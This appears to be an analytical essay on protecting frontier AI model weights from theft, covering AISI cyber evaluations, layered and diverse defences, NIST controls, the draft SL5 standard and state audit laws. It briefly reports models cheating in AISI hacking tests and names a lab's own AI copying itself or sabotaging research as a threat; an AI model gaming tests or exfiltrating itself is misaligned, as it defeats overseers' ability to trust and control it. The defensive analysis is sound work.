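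AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that the leading open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with the older closed models in the comparison, $46 with one open model and $1.19 with another that did not get as far. Frontier labs therefore have a few months to search their defences for flaws using better models than most thieves have. If all five labs shared a design, the one with the best model could search it on behalf of the others. A leading state may have capable models that it does not publish, so it could trail the labs by less.

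### What AISI's tests do not measure

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* is the best evidence of the general direction. The institute measures the length of the hacking tasks that models can reliably complete, in hours of expert work. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and the two leading models of that spring did better than either trend predicted. It is reasonable to infer that *F* is falling, but the doubling time does not show how fast. A model that can do longer tasks may still fail to find any flaw in a design whose engineers have spent years removing them.

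AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are small simulated company networks with deliberate weaknesses. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete takeover of one by a model, in April 2026, and a newer version of Mythos Preview had defeated a second range by May. In these tests the model starts with access to the network, which has no active defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore says it can't be sure that the model could attack a well-defended system. OpenAI's decision to rate Astra as Critical suggests that models can now attack some well-defended systems, but the rating doesn't measure how much an attack would cost.

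Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics question the excitement about Mythos in particular, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 does about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. This is a fair criticism of the attention Mythos received, but it is little comfort to a lab, because it means that two companies had reached this level within weeks of each other.

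The tests can also underestimate what an attacker could do. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a paper on AISI's ranges, found that models got further the more computing power they used, with no sign of a limit. Each doubling of computing power added about the same amount of progress. If searching for flaws in a lab's defences works the same way, five labs that pooled their computing power would gain a little over two doublings, which would help but would not make their search five times as good. An attacker with five times the budget would get the same benefit. The tests can overestimate an attacker too. AISI found models cheating in all its hacking tests, so a success does not always mean that the model broke in as the designers intended.

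AISI plans ranges with active monitoring and people or software responding to the intruder, but does not seem to have published results from one. Such results would provide more information about *m* at a frontier lab than the present tests do. To learn about *s*, the institute would need a different experiment. It could let a model break into one defended network, then give it a second network with a different design, and compare the effort it needs to break into the second with that of a model that had never seen the first.

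## Combining a common standard with different defences

Most of the comparisons so far have been about variety across labs, with each lab guarding its own model in its own way. That makes total failure rarer but does little to prevent a first theft. A lab can also put different defences in series, so that a thief has to get through all of them to reach the model. This makes even a first theft less likely.

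Suppose three companies each make a device for guarding model weights. Each product has a 20 percent chance of containing a flaw that a thief can exploit, and the flaws are independent. If three labs buy one device each, from different makers, the chance that at least one lab loses its weights is 49 percent, and the chance that all three do is 0.8 percent. Now suppose every lab buys all three devices and puts them one behind another. A thief can steal weights only if all three products are flawed, which has a 0.8 percent chance, and in that case he can rob every lab. The chance that all three labs lose their weights is unchanged, but the chance that at least one does has fallen from 49 to 0.8 percent, even though the labs now have identical defences.

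The labs pay for nine devices instead of three and accept more outages. If each device has a 5 percent chance of breaking down in a year and blocks all traffic when it does, a lab's yearly risk of being cut off rises from 5 percent with one device to 14 percent with three in series.

### Three layers in front of one model

The benefit depends on whether the layers fail independently. The table shows the chance that a thief gets through three layers that each fail 20 percent of the time.

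| How the layers' failures are related | All three fail |
|---|---|
| They share every weakness | 20% |
| A common cause defeats all three 5% of the time | 5.4% |
| They are independent | 0.8% |

The middle row uses the same formula as the earlier model of five labs. If the common cause has a 5 percent chance, each layer must fail on its own about 15.8 percent of the time to keep its total risk at 20 percent. The chance that all three fail is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158³, or 5.4 percent.

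Nearly all of that 5.4 percent comes from the common cause, so adding more layers of the same kind hardly helps. A fourth layer would lower the risk to 5.1 percent, and even the eight layers in RAND's definition of SL5 would lower it only to 5.0 percent. If the eight layers were independent, they would all fail together only about once in 390,000 attempts. Halving the common cause lowers the risk for three layers to 3.1 percent. A lab with three decent layers should therefore look for what they have in common before it adds a fourth.

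Layers are in series only if they lie on the same route to the weights. A burglar must get past both a locked building and an encrypted disk, but an engineer with a badge and a password passes both during normal work. Anthropic's three kinds of chip are side by side, even though they belong to one lab, because each kind holds its own copy of the weights.

### Keeping layers from failing together

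Buying successive layers of defence from different suppliers protects against a flaw in one product or tampering at its maker. Both products will still share any mistake in a protocol they both follow or a library both makers copied. The lab must also configure and patch two products, and a thief can try to get in through either supplier's staff or updates.

That extra exposure is acceptable for encryption devices in series, since a thief who takes over the outer one finds only data that the inner one has already encrypted. It is much less acceptable for security software that needs full control of the machine it protects. If a lab installs two such programs, an attacker can take over the machine through a flaw in either one, so the second program adds another way in.

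Different products still fail together if the same administrator runs them. Suppose each administrator has a 1 percent chance of being corrupt or hacked. If access to the weights requires two particular people, the chance that both are compromised is 1 in 10,000, but if either can grant access alone, the risk is about 2 percent. In practice a lab needs cover for nights and holidays, so it might have ten administrators, any two of whom can approve access. The chance that at least two are compromised is then about 0.4 percent. That is lower than the 1 percent risk of relying on one person, but about 40 times the risk with a fixed pair, and it gives a foreign intelligence service ten people to approach. The layers also need separate keys and login systems, or a single stolen signing key, like the one in the Microsoft case, could open them all. However, a lab that loses one of these keys may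 lock itself out.

Staged updates keep a faulty or malicious update from reaching every layer at once, as CrowdStrike's faulty update reached every customer's Windows machines. But the machines updated last keep the old flaws for longer, while attackers can compare the old and new versions to find out what the update fixed. A lab could install urgent security fixes quickly and everything else slowly, but anyone who tampered with an update would presumably mark it urgent.

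Independent test teams can find the designers' mistaken assumptions, which may affect every layer of defence. But the testers need access to the system, and their list of weaknesses would be very useful to a thief. A tester who works for several labs can also repeat one mistake at all of them, as Irregular did, and even separate teams may overlook the same hard problems.

### NIST's two diversity controls

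The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes two of these ideas in its catalogue of security measures, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). Under control SC-29, on heterogeneity, an organisation must "employ a diverse set of information technologies" for the components it specifies. This is meant to limit the damage from a flaw in any one technology, protect against failures with a common cause, including attacks through suppliers, and make an attacker do more work. NIST also warns that diversity can add complexity and overhead, which may lead to mistakes and unauthorised settings. This warning is similar to Schneier's objection about cost.

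Control PL-8(2), on supplier diversity, requires an organisation to obtain the protections at particular locations and layers from different suppliers. NIST's example is software that detects malicious programs. Suppliers update their products at different times and have different priorities, so using several products in different places makes it more likely that at least one will detect a new threat.

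An organisation could follow either control without gaining much independence, because one supplier may sell two different technologies, and two suppliers may sell products built on the same technology. According to CSF Tools' *SC-29*, NIST doesn't include the heterogeneity control in its Low, Moderate or High baselines, the sets of controls it recommends for systems of increasing importance. An organisation can therefore meet the High baseline while using one firm's products throughout.

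### A common standard or a common product

A common standard sets a result that every lab must reach, whereas a common implementation gives every lab the same product with the same settings. For example, a standard could limit how fast data can leave a lab's protected network. If a model's weights fill two terabytes and a lab wants copying them to take at least a year, it must limit the outflow to about 5.5 gigabytes a day, which is still enough for about 900 million English words. One lab might enforce this with a deliberately slow network card and another with a specially built optical link. Both would meet the standard, and a flaw in one device would not help a thief facing the other.

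The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is the most detailed attempt so far to write such requirements for frontier labs. Thiergart and five colleagues on the SL5 Task Force wrote version 0.1, a draft dated March 2026 and posted online in May. About 100 specialists from labs, government and data centre companies worked on the technical side. Those thanked in the draft include OpenAI's head of information security, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, and former senior security staff from Google DeepMind and the NSA. Neither they nor their employers necessarily endorse everything in it.

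The draft covers measures that take years to prepare. The aim is that by 2028 or 2029 a lab could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to.

- The network that develops and runs the protected models has no connection to outside networks. The weights stay in isolated enclaves, each inside a single facility, where only tested and cryptographically signed code can run. Any transfer above an enclave's data limit must travel on encrypted drives, which may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.
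- The buildings follow rules that US intelligence agencies use for rooms where people handle secrets. They need shielding against stray radio signals, and double doors that stop an intruder from following an employee in.
- The chips decrypt data only inside themselves and deny the host computer access to it. Chipmakers have to design this in from the start, so labs must ask for it years ahead.
- Staff fall into five levels of sensitivity. Only people at the highest level may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times.

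### Whether the SL5 Standard encourages variety

The SL5 Standard applies SC-29 only to the encryption devices on network links between facilities. Labs must install at least two of these devices in series on each link, made by different companies. This follows the NSA's "Rule of Two" and is a clear case of diversity in series. Even if every lab bought the same pair, a thief on that link would have to defeat both devices. But the two manufacturers could still use the same encryption library. The draft tells labs to investigate their suppliers' own suppliers, but it doesn't require the two devices to use separate libraries.

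The draft is much less firm elsewhere. It says labs should diversify their suppliers of critical components "where feasible", and use other precautions if the market offers too little choice. It does not include PL-8(2), require labs to stage updates, or address differences between labs. Version 0.1 is only a partial list, so later versions may fill some of these gaps.

Several requirements would probably lead labs to buy the same products. The encryption devices must pass a US government certification, FIPS 140-3 at Level 3, which limits the devices a lab can buy. The choice of chips may be even narrower. Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't meet the requirements because their memory protection depends on the host's processor, and the draft lists whether suitable chips will be available in time as an open question. If only one company makes them, every lab that wants SL5 will have to buy from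 it.

The chips must also reject any firmware (the built-in software that controls them) that the manufacturer has not signed. This is a sensible way to stop an intruder at a lab from replacing the firmware, but it makes the manufacturer's signing key a common point of failure for all its customers. Someone who stole the key might be able to switch off the memory protection at several labs, but would still need a way to get the altered firmware onto their isolated networks.

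Prototypes may encourage uniformity more than the text of the standard does. By August 2026 the team was building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier labs, according to MATS, a research training programme. A lab short of specialists will find it much easier to copy a working prototype than to build its own system from a list of requirements. Copying does little harm as long as the layers in the prototype really differ from one another.

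### Government overlays and audit duties

NIST is also preparing overlays, which are selections of controls from SP 800-53 adapted to a particular use. The SL5 Standard is itself an overlay. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* proposes five, including one for developers. The project had "AI" in its name until October 2026, when NIST changed the name under a presidential order. By early December NIST had published only a concept paper and an outline of the overlay on predictive AI, so nobody can yet tell whether developers will have to consider SC-29. Following the overlays will be voluntary in any case, since NIST invites organisations to adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

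State law goes further on checking than on design. The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| SL5 Standard | Voluntary draft | None required; the lab's own security chief or site manager approves its secure buildings |
| NIST overlays | Voluntary; no developer overlay yet | None so far |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July 2026 | Yearly independent audit from 2028 |
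| California SB 53, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted; SB 53 in force since January 2026 | Optional audits, with rules on who may do them |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No audit duty |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge | External auditors, with no legal duty |

Illinois has the only US law that requires outside audits of AI developers, according to DLA Piper (2026). It covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Each must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law leaves the choice of protections to each lab, so labs under the same duty can use different defences.

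The weakness is that the auditor checks the lab against a framework the lab wrote, so two labs with very different protections could both pass. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports on a panel where Matt Schruers said that lawmakers first have to define what an audit would measure, and suggested turning to established standards bodies. Schruers heads the trade group that published *CyberInsecurity* in 2003. A Utah legislator on the same panel said that the state's legislators are considering how to avoid conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

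Audits could make labs more alike even if the law doesn't require them to use the same defences. An Illinois framework must describe how the lab uses national and international standards, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). A lab that buys the usual product can point to the usual standard, but a lab with an unusual and perhaps better defence has to persuade the auditor that it works. California adds a legal incentive, because a court may consider an audit under SB 813 when somebody sues a developer for harm. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that the state must also let companies reuse audits done for similar purposes. This saves money, but whatever one checklist omits may then go unchecked for several purposes.

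California's rules protect the independence of testing by barring auditors from reviewing their own earlier work or assigning anyone who was responsible for the subject at the audited company in the past twelve months. But auditors must also keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so an auditor with several labs as clients could become an attractive target. The Illinois law partly addresses this risk. According to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, the auditor can see unredacted material, but the lab may impose its own security rules. A lab could, for instance, let auditors read the most sensitive documents only on its premises.

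### One omission in every lab

A common standard can leave the same gaps in every lab that does no more than follow it. The SL5 Standard's limit on outgoing data, for instance, works only if the weights are much larger than anything that legitimately leaves the enclave. The standard acknowledges this and requires other controls where it isn't true. Even where it is true, the limit gives little protection to research secrets, which take up far less space. The draft, version 0.1, also leaves out measures aimed specifically at a lab's own AI trying to copy itself or sabotage research, although it counts this among the threats and a later version will probably cover it.

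The gain in quality can still be worth the risk. Suppose five labs each have an independent 20 percent chance of theft. A standard reduces this to 5 percent but introduces a 1 percent chance of a blind spot that exposes them all. The chance of at least one theft falls from 67 to 23 percent, while the chance of losing all five rises from 0.03 to 1 percent. On the earlier scale, where a first theft counts as 1 unit of harm and losing all five labs adds *B*, the standard is worth having unless *B* exceeds about 45.

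The labs could also reduce the danger by each adding one layer of its own outside the standard. If that layer stops four out of five thefts through the blind spot, and the labs' layers fail independently, the chance of losing all five this way falls from 1 percent to about 1 in 300,000. If a tenth of the extra layers' risk is common to all the labs, the chance is still only about 1 in 5,000. This uses both kinds of diversity, because each extra layer is in series with the standard ones and differs from the extra layers at other labs. Some good engineers at each lab would have to spend time on it.

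### Poor work that meets the standard

A lab that can choose how to meet a standard may meet it badly. This matters less when a thief must get through several layers in turn than when whole designs stand side by side. If one encryption device has a 5 percent chance of failing and a second has a 40 percent chance, and the failures are independent, a thief gets past both 2 percent of the time. The poor device still more than halves the risk, although the lab might have done better to spend the money on improving the good one. When a defence has no second layer behind it, nothing makes up for poor work. A badly written rule about who may read the weights, for example, is as dangerous under a good standard as without one.

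Testing whether the defences work can catch some of this, whichever product a lab has chosen. The SL5 Standard includes a NIST control under which organisations regularly try to smuggle data out of their own networks. But labs would run these tests themselves, and the draft leaves open whether a company's certification of its own secure buildings provides any real assurance. An outside team that attacked the defences would be a much better check than an auditor who compares the lab's procedures with its framework.

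Another possibility is to let labs choose from a short list of products that such a team has already attacked. This would keep out the worst products and leave some variety. With three approved products and five labs, though, at least two labs would use the same one, and a thief would know which three to study. A short list is therefore safer for components that a lab uses in pairs, such as the encryption devices, than for those it uses singly. It would be hardest to apply to the chips, because there may not be even one suitable product.
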